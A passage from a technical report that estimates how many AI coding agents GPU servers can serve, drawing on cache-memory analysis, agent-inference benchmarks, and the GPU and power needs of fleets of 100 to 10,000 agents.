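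CONCUR limits how many agents may use the model at once, with a rule based on how internet connections avoid congestion. While less than 20% of the cache memory is in use, CONCUR admits two more agents at each step. If use exceeds 50% and fewer than 20% of lookups find data in the cache, it halves the number of agents. A fixed limit works less well because contexts grow, so a number that is safe at the start can be too high an hour later. With CONCUR, the 40 DeepSeek agents finished in 2,043 seconds, 1.9 times as fast as without it. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, 256 agents on eight H100s finished 4.09 times as fast.

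Counting agents doesn't show how much memory each one needs. The system in *MARS* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks each new task's opening context against the free memory, and admits smaller tasks first when memory is short. Sub-agents share their parent's slot, because a parent could otherwise wait forever for a sub-agent that the server won't admit. In one test, every system had 8.2 million tokens of new input, but the existing systems processed between 12.9 and 56 million because they kept rebuilding caches. Rebuilds made up 37% to 85% of their prefill work. MARS eliminated nearly all the rebuilds.

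Across several GPUs and two models, MARS cut the average time to finish a task by a factor of 1.59 to 7.56 compared with the fastest alternative. With complete coding agents, including their tools, the factor was only 1.17 to 1.87, because faster model calls don't shorten the time tools take. The second range is more realistic for estimating a fleet's hardware needs.

A scheduler that finishes each task sooner can still finish fewer tasks overall. Guo and colleagues' scheduler completed tasks 1.64 times as fast as vLLM with its own cache reuse, but its peak output was about 30% below that of a scheduler designed for throughput. An operator whose agents work overnight might prefer the higher output, even if each task takes longer.

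### Moving caches to ordinary memory

A server can also offload caches from the GPUs to its ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful, and copy them back when the agents return. In the H200 example, fetching a 10.7 GB cache over eight links of 64 GB a second each would take at least 21 milliseconds, compared with more than a second to recompute it.

Moving waiting agents' caches to ordinary memory would free all 92 places in GPU memory for agents that are writing. Each would write about half as fast as when 38 were writing at once, so it would spend about 60% of its time writing, and the server could support about 155 concurrent agents instead of 92. The extra caches would need about 700 GB of ordinary memory. Total output would rise by only 18%, because the GPUs would spend most of each pass reading caches. Offloading therefore helps operators who need many agents in progress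 more than those who need the most text per hour.

Whether it helps at all depends on how much ordinary memory is available. While one agent waits, the server works through the contexts of all the others, so the memory has to hold roughly:

cache to keep = (agents − 1) × average context × cache per token

Shao and colleagues tested this formula with 16 coding agents on eight H20s, GPUs that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The agents used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with an average context of 33,000 tokens, and the formula gave 11.4 GiB per GPU. Each run repeated the same recorded work with a different amount of ordinary memory.

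| Ordinary memory per GPU | Input tokens processed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 million | 212 minutes |
| 5 GiB | 76.7 million | 209 minutes |
| 10 GiB | 23.5 million | 161 minutes |
| 20 GiB | 5.3 million | 128 minutes |

With 5 GiB, the server evicted 79% of what it had saved before any agent could use it. Beyond 20 GiB, more memory made almost no difference. Without any offloading, halving the number of agents also cut the time for the same work from 212 to 159 minutes.

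Whether offloading helps also depends on the chip. It shortened runs by about 9% on RTX 3090 gaming cards and by 40% on H20s with enough memory. On H800s, which do arithmetic much faster but have the same link to ordinary memory, it made every run 8% to 87% slower. Recomputing takes little time on a fast chip, especially with a model that has only 3.3 billion active parameters. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs far more arithmetic per token, so offloading should be worthwhile on faster chips as well.

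In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) added solid-state drives as a third level of storage. They ran up to 20 agents on one H100 with 94 GB of memory, using a similar 30-billion-parameter model. After loading the weights, the GPU had 32 GiB left for caches, but 20 agents with about 69,000 tokens each needed 127 GiB in total. The GPU could work on only four to nine requests at a time, and up to half of the agents were waiting for their caches to load. Reading a 5 GiB cache from the drives took 1 to 2.5 seconds.

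TripleKV uses the tool's running time to hide that delay. It only has to predict when the tool will finish, because the cache each agent will need is already known. For a web search, for example, TripleKV multiplies the number of queries by the typical time per query. Its predictions were off by 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 for an earlier system. Just before the agent returns, TripleKV copies the cache from the drive to ordinary memory and keeps it there until the agent has used it. Copying the cache from memory to the GPU takes about 200 milliseconds.

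The share of requests that had to wait for a drive fell from 45–76% to under 10%. TripleKV handled up to 40% more requests than vLLM with the same three levels of storage, but it handled no more on command-line tasks. Copying caches to the GPU in advance worked badly because they took up memory that other agents could have used.

Production services face the same problem on a far larger scale. Arya and colleagues estimated that keeping the cache of every open Deep Research session would take 502 TB of GPU memory at the busiest moment, when 11,358 were open. They had to assume the cache layout of Llama-2-70B because Microsoft's models are confidential, so the real figure may be much lower. Dropping caches after an hour of inactivity would reduce the total to 141 TB and raise the share of calls that had to rebuild their context only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

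They also simulated a much tighter limit, a tenth of the memory that the busiest hour needed. Evicting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to rebuild theirs. Even with perfect knowledge of which session would return next, 31% still had to. Keeping older caches at 4 bits per number instead of 16 lowered the share to 14%, but the simulation left out conversion time and any loss in answer quality.

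More memory can't help if an agent's next request goes to a different machine. Deep Research calls reused 89% of their context on average when they stayed on one installation of a model, but 29% after moving to another installation in the same region. A fleet on scattered hardware would have to keep each agent on one machine or transfer the agent's cache whenever it moved. Transferring the 10.7 GB cache would take about a minute and a half over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit a second.

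### Separate machines for prefill and decode

A long prefill can hold up every other agent on the server. One remedy is to process it in small pieces between the other agents' turns. When vLLM limited each long request to 512 tokens per step with DeepSeek V4 Pro, throughput rose by up to 93%, but the long requests took longer to start.

Large operators often process input on one group of machines, then send the resulting cache over a fast network to another group that writes the output. They can set up each group for its own task, but they have to match the groups' capacities. vLLM recommends measuring how many requests a second each group can handle and setting the ratio accordingly.

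In the H200 example, a normal turn takes 32 milliseconds of prefill and 64 of decode, so each prefill server would need two decode servers. If every turn had to rebuild its context, each decode server would need 18 prefill servers. Sub-agents also increase the share of prefill work, because they often start with new contexts. An operator with only one or two servers has little to gain from running prefill and decode on separate servers.

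### 384 agents on a B300 server

Tests with current chips give a better idea of how much context real agents hold. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two eight-GPU servers, one with B200s and one with B300s, which have 50% more memory. Each server also had 3 TB of ordinary memory for offloading.

| Server | Agent sessions | Tokens cached on the GPUs | Input found on the GPUs | Input found in ordinary memory |
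|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 384 | about 43 million | 91% | 1.4% |
| B200 | 196 | about 22 million | 73% | nearly 20% |

Dividing cached tokens by sessions gives about 112,000 tokens per agent in both cases. The B300 result is the better estimate of how much context an agent holds, because its GPUs had room for nearly all the context in use. On the B200 server, agents kept a good deal more context in ordinary memory, so 112,000 is only the part that fitted on the GPUs.

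The server with 50% more memory than the B200 server had nearly twice as much room for caches, because both have to hold the same weights. The figures fit if weights and other fixed data take up roughly half of the B200 server's memory. Any memory beyond that can hold agents' caches. Older H200 servers can run DeepSeek V4 Pro for a few agents, but SemiAnalysis found that delays became unreasonable with more, because the GPUs had too little memory and relied heavily on offloading.

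The number of agents a server can run can depend more on the design of the model's cache than on the model's size. At 112,000 tokens, an agent on Llama-3-70B would need 37 GB of cache, so the H200 server could hold 26 such agents and the B300 server about 59. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 23 times as many parameters, yet the B300 server ran 384 agents on it.

### Kimi K3's smaller cache

Kimi K3 saves memory differently. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and in its ordinary form every layer stores data for every token. K3 uses ordinary attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, and compresses the data those layers store. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary however long the context becomes.

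*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a 2026 paper on another model that uses KDA, explains how the summary works. For each new token, the layer looks up what the summary already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes only the difference. Older information fades at different rates in different parts of the summary. The summary can't keep every detail, so the 24 remaining layers give the model direct access to the whole context.

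K3 needs about 24 GiB of cache for a context of a million tokens, according to a calculation in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). A model of the same depth and width that stored full keys and values in every layer would need 2.5 TiB, 107 times as much. Both figures assume dimensions that Moonshot AI hasn't published. The comparison also overstates KDA's effect, since much of the saving comes from compression in the other layers. If all 93 layers used compressed attention, the cache would be about 93 GiB, so KDA reduces it by a factor of nearly four. That agrees with Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, in which KDA cut memory use by up to 75%, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

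Under the same assumptions, an agent with 112,000 tokens of context would need about 3 GB of cache on K3, a twelfth of what it would need on Llama-3-70B, even though K3 has 40 times as many parameters. The saving is smaller for short contexts because the summaries have a fixed size, and below about 8,000 tokens they take up more room than the rest of the cache.

An operator also needs suitable software to get the full benefit. The common way of splitting a model across GPUs puts a copy of K3's compressed cache on each one, so eight GPUs would use more than 20 GB for that agent. vLLM avoids this by giving each GPU a different stretch of the context. Reusing earlier context is also harder, because KDA overwrites its summary with every token, so the server can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy there. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that saving a copy at every token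 would take far too much memory, so the software saves them only at selected points, such as the end of a turn.

Kimi K3.1 Pro should need less memory per agent than K3, because vLLM lists support for storing the model's compressed cache at 8 or 4 bits per number instead of the 16 assumed in the K3 calculation. It also uses sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the context for each token, so long contexts should slow its agents less.

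## Measured capacity in agents per GPU and per megawatt

Memory limits how many agents a server can hold, but a server often becomes too slow to be useful before its memory is full. Agent benchmarks therefore set a service level, which is a minimum writing speed for each agent and usually a maximum wait for the first token. Capacity is the number of agents a system can serve without falling below that level. Results from 2026 range from 800 to 61,400 agents per megawatt, but they come from different models and chips and use different definitions of power.

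Most of the measurements concern three generations of NVIDIA chips. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, and the B200 and B300 are from the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell chips in racks called GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, each of which connects 72 GPUs closely enough to serve a model as one machine. Vera Rubin, the newest generation, also comes in racks of 72 GPUs.

### Workloads and service levels

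AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays sessions in which open models fixed problems in public code repositories. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that sessions run for up to 200 turns and that the average model call has about 27,000 input tokens. The original version of the test doubled the number of agents until the system missed its target, then searched for the highest number that met it.

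AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark from the previous section, has much longer contexts because it is based on recordings of SemiAnalysis staff working with coding agents. Quilici and colleagues report that in the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens (less than in the full dataset), but one call in ten exceeded 272,000. AgentX runs each system for an hour at several loads and plots throughput against speed. It has no pass mark, so readers can choose the speed they need.

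The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) accepts new results for its MLPerf Endpoints leaderboard on a rolling basis. The leaderboard's agent test combines coding with business workflows. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes more than 900 sessions with over 30,000 turns. The business agents all start with the same long set of rules and tool descriptions, so they can share much of their cache. According to NVIDIA (2026), the median context in the longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

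| Benchmark | Input per model call | Speed behind the results below | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentPerf | 27,000 tokens on average | 20 or 30 tokens a second for three quarters of requests | Measured, GPUs and their memory only |
| AgentX | median of 88,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 50 tokens a second for nine in ten requests | Provisioned |
| MLPerf Endpoints | about 30,000 at first, up to 200,000 later | 50 tokens a second on average, including the wait for the first token | "Operating" or "provisioned", depending on the passage |

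Provisioned power is the power a site must reserve for its equipment, whether or not the equipment uses all of it. AA-AgentPerf and AgentX replace tool calls with timed pauses, typically of one second in AA-AgentPerf and nearly four in AgentX, so their results exclude the computers that would run the agents' browsers, compilers and other tools.

### Results with DeepSeek V4 Pro

In the first AA-AgentPerf results, according to NVIDIA, GB300 racks supported 57.5 agents per GPU and 61,400 per megawatt, while H200 servers supported 1.4 per GPU and 2,600 per megawatt. At those rates, a full GB300 rack would support about 4,100 agents, and a server with eight H200s would support 11. Dividing agents per GPU by agents per megawatt gives a power draw of about 940 watts for each GB300 GPU and 540 for each H200. That is about 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 385 on the H200.

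These figures cover only the power drawn by the GPUs. In the first section's example, the whole site drew nearly twice as much power as its GPUs. At that ratio, an agent on a GB300 rack would need about 31 watts of facility power, and a megawatt from the grid would support around 33,000 agents.

NVIDIA and Artificial Analysis state different speeds for the same test. NVIDIA lists service levels of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second and gives its capacity figures for the lowest. Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180. At the lowest level, both require 95% of requests to receive their first token within 10 seconds. If the test used 30 tokens a second, an operator who accepts 20 could probably run somewhat more than 57.5 agents on each GPU.

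Newer AA-AgentPerf results no longer give a number of agents. In September, Artificial Analysis' public dashboard, *AA-AgentPerf*, plotted concurrent agents per megawatt. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced that chart with one of total throughput per megawatt for the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* defines throughput as all input and output tokens, including input the server reads from its cache. Converting throughput to a number of agents requires knowing how many tokens an agent uses per second.

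AgentX results give an idea of that rate. vLLM published the set-ups with the highest throughput among those where at least nine in ten requests ran at more than 50 tokens a second. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 12 GB300 GPUs served 256 sessions, or 21 per GPU, and each GPU handled 83,000 tokens a second. Each session therefore processed about 3,900 tokens a second, nearly all of them from cache. The same calculation gives about 3,900 for Kimi K3 and 5,800 for MiniMax M3, an open model with 428 billion parameters. The rate per agent should be lower in AA-AgentPerf, where contexts are much shorter.

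Operators who can accept slower responses get more from the same hardware. The B300 server in the previous section held 384 AgentX sessions on eight GPUs, or 48 per GPU, but it didn't have to meet vLLM's speed limit. Quilici and colleagues also describe a scheduling change in SGLang, another free serving program, that raised V4 Pro's output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. They consider waits beyond 5 to 10 seconds borderline for a live service but acceptable for batch jobs and very long-running agents. A fleet that works through a list of tasks overnight could tolerate a minute's wait per turn.

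### Results with Kimi K3

Kimi K3 needs far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In vLLM's AgentX results, 16 GB300 GPUs served 48 Kimi K3 sessions at 62.7 tokens a second. That is three sessions per GPU, a seventh of the number with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, from November, has results for K3 on two generations of rack. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares them at 50 or more tokens a second. The Vera Rubin result is provisional.

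| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Concurrent requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Average speed per request | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Wait for first token (90% of requests) | up to 4.7 s | up to 2.3 s |
| Total output | 41,414 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Requests per GPU | 32 | 1 |
| Requests per megawatt | about 10,150 | 800 |

NVIDIA's technical article calls the power "provisioned" in its text and "operating" in its footnote. The GB300 figure is exactly 1,250 watts per GPU, which looks more like an allocation than a measurement. Neither figure is comparable with the GPU-only numbers from AA-AgentPerf. MLPerf also counts requests, and an agent waiting for a slow tool has no request in progress. So with slower tools, the same system might support more agents than the table suggests, if it had room for their caches.

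At 1,250 watts per request, the GB300 system used more power for each K3 agent than the four Mac Studios in the second section, which draw about 1,000 watts to run one. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the rack wrote almost four times as fast and started answering within 2.3 seconds, while the Macs can take six minutes to read a long context. Still, a rack that has to respond this fast may save no power over home machines.

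The MLPerf result for GB300 also looks weak beside the AgentX one. Both systems served 48 sessions or requests with K3, but the MLPerf system used three times as many GPUs. The speed requirements were similar. vLLM's 62.7 tokens a second excludes the wait for the first token. On MLPerf's measure, which includes that wait, it would be about 47 tokens a second for a typical output of 444 tokens after a wait of 2.3 seconds. That figure describes the slower requests, so the average would have been higher.

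### Two sessions or 150 on the same 16 GPUs

umans.ai, a self-funded company that sells access to open models, tested K3 in the week after its release. Its post *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports results for two servers with eight B200s each, the smallest B200 system that can hold the model. The company tried two serving programs on them.

With vLLM, each server ran its own copy of the serving engine, and the experts were spread over all 16 GPUs. The system could safely handle two agent sessions, which ran well at 50 to 64 tokens a second. When the company tried four and then eight, the cache filled to between 95% and 98% and the sessions stopped making progress. Before the company added a draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens, the cache had room for 3.3 million tokens, enough for about 22 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the limit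 of two, and immature software probably accounts for much of it.

With SGLang, the company divided every session's cache among all 16 GPUs. That made room for 22.7 million tokens, or about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens. However, the GPUs can't generate tokens fast enough for that many sessions. In tests with new prompts of 8,192 tokens, total output levelled off at 400 to 430 tokens a second. If all 150 agents were generating at once, each would get fewer than three tokens a second. If 41% of them were, as in the coding traces from the first section, each would get about seven. Agents with intact caches need less prefill than these prompts, so the real speeds could be higher.

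The company also replayed agent sessions on the SGLang set-up, eight at a time. Total output was 174 tokens a second, and nine in ten requests ran at 18.7 tokens a second or more. Eight sessions on 16 GPUs is a better guide to this hardware's capacity than two or 150, at least with the software of early August.

umans.ai chose B300s for its live service. It used one server for prefill and another for decode, and this pair handled 64 requests at once, or four per GPU, with every request writing at 32 tokens a second or faster. A single B300 server also produced three times as much output per GPU as the B200 pair when both had 16 requests.

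### Context, speed and model size

The next table collects the results. AgentX doesn't report power for these runs, so the per-megawatt figures for AgentX are estimates that assume the 1,250 watts per GPU from MLPerf.

| Model and hardware | Test | Tokens/s per agent | Agents per GPU | Agents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | AA-AgentPerf | 20 or 30 | 57.5 | 61,400 (GPU-only) |
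| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | AgentX | 58 | 21 | about 17,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | AA-AgentPerf | 20 or 30 | 1.4 | 2,600 (GPU-only) |
| Kimi K3, Vera Rubin | MLPerf Endpoints | 50 | 32 | about 10,150 |
| Kimi K3, GB300 | AgentX | 63 | 3 | about 2,400 |
| Kimi K3, GB300 | MLPerf Endpoints | 56 | 1 | 800 |
| Kimi K3, B200 | umans.ai, SGLang | 19 | 0.5 | no power figure |
| Kimi K3, B200 | umans.ai, vLLM | 50–64 | 0.13 | no power figure |

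The number of agents per GPU fell by a factor of 2.7 between the two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300, which shows the combined effect of context and speed. AgentX has contexts about three times as long, and vLLM required roughly twice the speed. The drop might have been larger without the software improvements between June and September and AgentX's longer pauses between turns, which leave the GPUs more time for other agents.

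A GPU can handle many more requests at once in chat-style work, where requests carry no long history. In a July round of MLPerf Endpoints, CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran the older DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs and answered 16,384 single questions simultaneously, or 241 per GPU, at an average of 27 tokens a second each. A fleet-size estimate based on chat benchmarks could easily be several times too high.

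The next large difference comes from model size. On AgentX, with the same chip and similar speeds, K3 served a seventh as many sessions per GPU as V4 Pro. K3 needs only 2.1 times as much arithmetic per token, so other factors must contribute, probably including batch size. By the previous section's formula, each agent in a batch of 48 requires about 12 times as much expert reading as one in a batch of 1,024. This helps explain Moonshot AI's advice to serve K3 on at least 64 accelerators. K3's software was also newer, since vLLM published these results only six weeks after K3's weights came out.

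### Gains between chip generations

In the MLPerf comparison, Vera Rubin produced 11 times as much output per kilowatt as GB300 and 28 times as much per GPU. The chips themselves haven't improved nearly that much. In the training benchmarks Koparkar also reports, Vera Rubin was at most twice as fast per GPU.

Part of the difference comes from the weak GB300 result. By NVIDIA's ratings, 48 GB300 GPUs can read all of K3's weights in about 4 milliseconds, and a speed of 50 tokens a second allows 20 milliseconds per token, so the hardware should have been able to serve many more than 48 requests at that speed. Measured against the GB300 result on AgentX, Vera Rubin's advantage shrinks to about 11 times per GPU and, at 1,250 watts per GB300 GPU, about four times per kilowatt. The two workloads differ, so four is only a rough estimate.

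The advantage of a newer system over an older one also depends heavily on the required speed, and grows as that speed approaches the older system's maximum. Near that limit, the older system has to run small, inefficient batches, while the newer one still has time to spare for more agents. NVIDIA measured Vera Rubin at up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but at 160 tokens a second per user. Few fleets would need that speed, and at 20 tokens a second the advantage is probably much smaller. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* notes that these early results don't yet include the processors that would run tools.

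On AA-AgentPerf, Blackwell GB300 racks held 41 times as many agents per GPU as Hopper H200 servers and 24 times as many per megawatt, which NVIDIA advertised as "up to 20x". On AgentX, Blackwell's throughput per megawatt was up to 15 times Hopper's with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with K3.

The chip generation is thus one of the largest unknowns in inferring a fleet's size from its electricity use. With DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lowest AA-AgentPerf service level, 100 kilowatts of GPU power could support 260 agents on H200s or 6,140 on GB300s.

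### What software tuning adds

Better software can raise capacity several times over without new equipment. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes tests with Kimi K2.5, an earlier and smaller Kimi model, on the same 24 GB200 GPUs and the same agent sessions, with a context of about 200,000 tokens.

| Set-up | Sessions at once | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
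| Basic serving | 8 | about 105 | about 1,700 |
| With a draft model | 24 | about 95 | about 4,000 |
| With a draft model, sending sessions to the GPUs that hold their caches | 24 | about 85 | about 4,400 |
| Also with separate prefill and decode, and caches in ordinary memory | 32 | about 130 | about 5,400 |

The final set-up served four times as many sessions as the first and ran each one faster. Adding a draft model, a technique called speculative decoding, made the largest difference. The large model checks the draft model's guesses in a single pass, so it can produce several tokens in the time it would otherwise need for one.

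In umans.ai's tests of K3 on the B200 pair with SGLang, however, the draft model cut output by 27% and cache space by 80%. The software checked eight positions at a time and kept only 1.2 tokens on average. Draft models help most when the GPUs have spare computing capacity, which is often the case with few agents and long contexts. On a busy server, checking wrong guesses takes time away from other agents. umans.ai expects the result to change once the software can adjust the number of guesses to the load.

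Some improvements come from fixing faults. Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's serving program at first reused only 5.6% of earlier context with 48 AgentX sessions, because it kept discarding the matches it found. After a fix, it reused 96%. The Decoder reports that software improvements gave a 2.7-fold gain on unchanged NVIDIA hardware in another set of MLPerf tests. Artificial Analysis saw better set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro appear almost daily after the model's release.

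Operators can therefore run more agents on the hardware and electricity supply they already have by installing updates. A figure for agents per GPU from the month of a model's release is likely to be too low half a year later.

### How much of Hopper's weakness is software

Hopper chips matter for hidden fleets because many are already in use and older equipment is easier to obtain second-hand. Their poor results may partly reflect a lack of software work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* says that to run K3 well, Hopper needs tuning for groups of 32 GPUs and kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the GPU) written for this combination of chip and model. Nobody had produced either by August, and SemiAnalysis considered this a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

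In the AgentX figures, GB300's advantage over H200 was about five times as large with K3 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If V4 Pro runs reasonably well on Hopper, missing software could explain up to roughly that factor of five, but some of it must come from K3's size. The weights need at least 12 H200s, so the model must span two servers, and the network between servers is much slower than the connections inside a rack.

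V4 Pro probably isn't well tuned for Hopper either. By the memory estimate in the previous section, an H200 server should have room for about 10 million tokens of V4 Pro's cache, or more than 300 contexts of 27,000 tokens, if it stores the weights and cache in the same format as a B200 server. In AA-AgentPerf it supported 11 agents, so memory was not the limit. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up, but Artificial Analysis had to build the H200 set-up itself and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

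Better software wouldn't close the whole gap. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produces up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek-R1 in tests with fixed-length prompts, even though that model had received years of tuning for Hopper. Such ratios come from the speed at which the newer chip's advantage is largest, so its usual advantage is smaller. The H200 also has a hardware disadvantage with long contexts because it has about half as much memory per GPU as the GB300.

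A skilled operator who wrote the missing kernels might run several times as many K3 agents on Hopper hardware as the benchmarks suggest. Even then, H200s would probably need many times the power of GB300s to run the same fleet at the speeds these benchmarks require. The gap would be narrower if the operator accepted slow agents, since Quilici and colleagues found the H200 competitive with the B200 on cost when it served only a few V4 Pro sessions.

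## GPUs, power and cost for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents

Two divisions turn measured capacity into the hardware for a fleet:

GPUs = agents ÷ agents per GPU

megawatts = agents ÷ agents per megawatt

For DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 racks, NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per GPU and 61,400 agents per megawatt. A fleet of 1,000 agents would need 1,000 ÷ 57.5 = 17.4 GPUs and 1,000 ÷ 61,400 = 0.016 megawatts, or 16 kilowatts. The next table shows the same calculation for the other main results from the previous section.

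| Model and GPU | Tokens/s per agent | Context per call | GPUs for 100 agents | GPUs for 1,000 | GPUs for 10,000 | Power for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | 30 | 27,000 | 2 | 17 | 174 | 16 kW (GPU-only) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | 58 | about 88,000 | 5 | 47 | 470 | 59 kW (provisioned) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 30 | 27,000 | 71 | 714 | 7,140 | 385 kW (GPU-only) |
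| Kimi K3, Vera Rubin | 50 | 30,000 to 200,000 | 3 | 31 | 313 | 99 kW (provisioned) |
| Kimi K3, GB300 | 63 | about 90,000 to 140,000 | 33 | 333 | 3,330 | 417 kW (provisioned) |
| Kimi K3, GB300 | 56 | 30,000 to 200,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,250 kW (provisioned) |

The power for 1,000 agents ranges from 16 kilowatts to 1.25 megawatts, a factor of 77. Anyone can download the models at both ends of that range. Part of the difference arises because the figures define power differently, which a later table corrects for.

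The rows with 30 tokens a second use NVIDIA's stated speed. Artificial Analysis gave 20 for the same test, but the news site Forkast reported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, so NVIDIA's lower number of agents per megawatt most likely applies to 30.

The Vera Rubin row depends on a single provisional result. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that engineering samples of Vera Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as GB200 racks when running DeepSeek-R1. This outside test makes a large gain over Blackwell plausible, though a smaller one than the one in NVIDIA's headlines.

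### Why small fleets need more hardware per agent

Most of the GPU counts in the column for 100 agents are too low to hold the models. Two GB300 GPUs have 576 GB of memory, but V4 Pro needs roughly 750 GB before it stores anything for an agent. Three Vera Rubin GPUs have 864 GB, a little over half the size of Kimi K3's weights. An operator has to buy or rent enough memory for a whole copy of the model, however few agents will use it.

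A small fleet also gets less work from each GPU, because fewer agents share each read of the model's weights from memory. Artificial Analysis likewise found that whole racks served more agents per megawatt than single servers did.

The next table lists small systems that people have tested. Several results come from *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a July 2026 test by the Belgian research institute imec. The K3 figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing the throughput in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* by the 3,900 tokens a second that one AgentX session uses.

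| Model | Tested system | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one H200 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | four H200s | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | eight B200s | 8 to 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | eight B300s | 384, with no speed limit |
| Kimi K3 | eight B300s | about 12 at 50 tokens/s |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a small mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. The newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also runs on a small system. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists one set-up for it on a four-GPU GB300 tray and others on 8 or 12 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack. These trays are part of a 72-GPU rack, so an operator who wants only four GPUs would normally have to rent them from the rack's owner.

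For 100 agents on V4 Pro, one eight-GPU B300 server is the sensible minimum. That is four times the number of GPUs in the fleet table, but it leaves room for nearly 300 more agents. If slow responses are acceptable, three such servers could hold about 1,150 agents, so a fleet of 1,000 would need 24 GPUs, not far from the table's 17. Running 100 agents on K3 at 50 tokens a second would take eight B300 servers.

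For a fleet of 10,000 agents, rounding up to whole units hardly matters. The 174 GPUs for V4 Pro would occupy about two and a half GB300 racks.

For MiniMax M3, a smaller model, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers gave more throughput per dollar than racks, partly because the software that sends each request to the right GPU became a bottleneck.

### From GPU power to facility power

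In the V4 Pro result, each GB300 drew about 940 watts, counting only the GPU. Two published figures with a wider scope help convert this to facility power. In MLPerf, NVIDIA counted 1,250 watts per GB300 GPU. Quilici and colleagues run their benchmark on more than 1,000 chips of various kinds, which they say draw about 2 megawatts in total, or a little under 2,000 watts per chip. Neither source specifies how much cooling is included, so 1,250 to 2,000 watts is a reasonable range for one GB300 at a working site, or 1.3 to 2.1 times the GPU-only figure. The example in the first section has a ratio of 1.9, near the top of this range.

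The first section's ratio would underestimate facility power for H200s, at about 1,000 watts per GPU. The H200s drew only about 540 watts each in the benchmark, but a server's fans, processors and network cards don't use less power when its GPUs do. NVIDIA rates its own server with eight H200s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Another quarter for cooling and electrical losses would bring this to about 1,600 watts.

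The 100.9 kilowatts in NVIDIA's MLPerf result for Vera Rubin equals 3,150 watts per GPU. If that excludes cooling, the site would need about 3,900 watts per GPU.

| Fleet of 1,000 agents | Facility power |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 30 tokens/s | 22–35 kW |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 58 tokens/s | 59–94 kW |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200, 30 tokens/s | 0.7–1.1 MW |
| Kimi K3, Vera Rubin, 50 tokens/s | 99–123 kW |
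| Kimi K3, GB300, 63 tokens/s | 0.4–0.7 MW |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 56 tokens/s | 1.25–2 MW |

A site can reserve much more power than it uses. NVIDIA sells power-management software that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, which would be possible only if the original GPUs left some of their share unused. Actual power use might therefore be somewhat lower than the provisioned figures.

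### Computers for the agents' tools

These figures all exclude the machines on which agents run code or open web pages. A fleet needs processors and memory for this work, and NVIDIA sells whole racks of processors for it, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. In its test, imec gave each agent its own container, an isolated environment with separate files and programs, on ordinary processors rented from another company.

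Suppose each agent gets about two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. A fleet of 1,000 would need 2,000 cores and 4 TB of memory, which eight servers with 256 cores each could provide. The servers might draw 10 kilowatts in total, plus cooling. An agent that compiles large programs would need more, while one that mostly waits for websites could share a core with several others.

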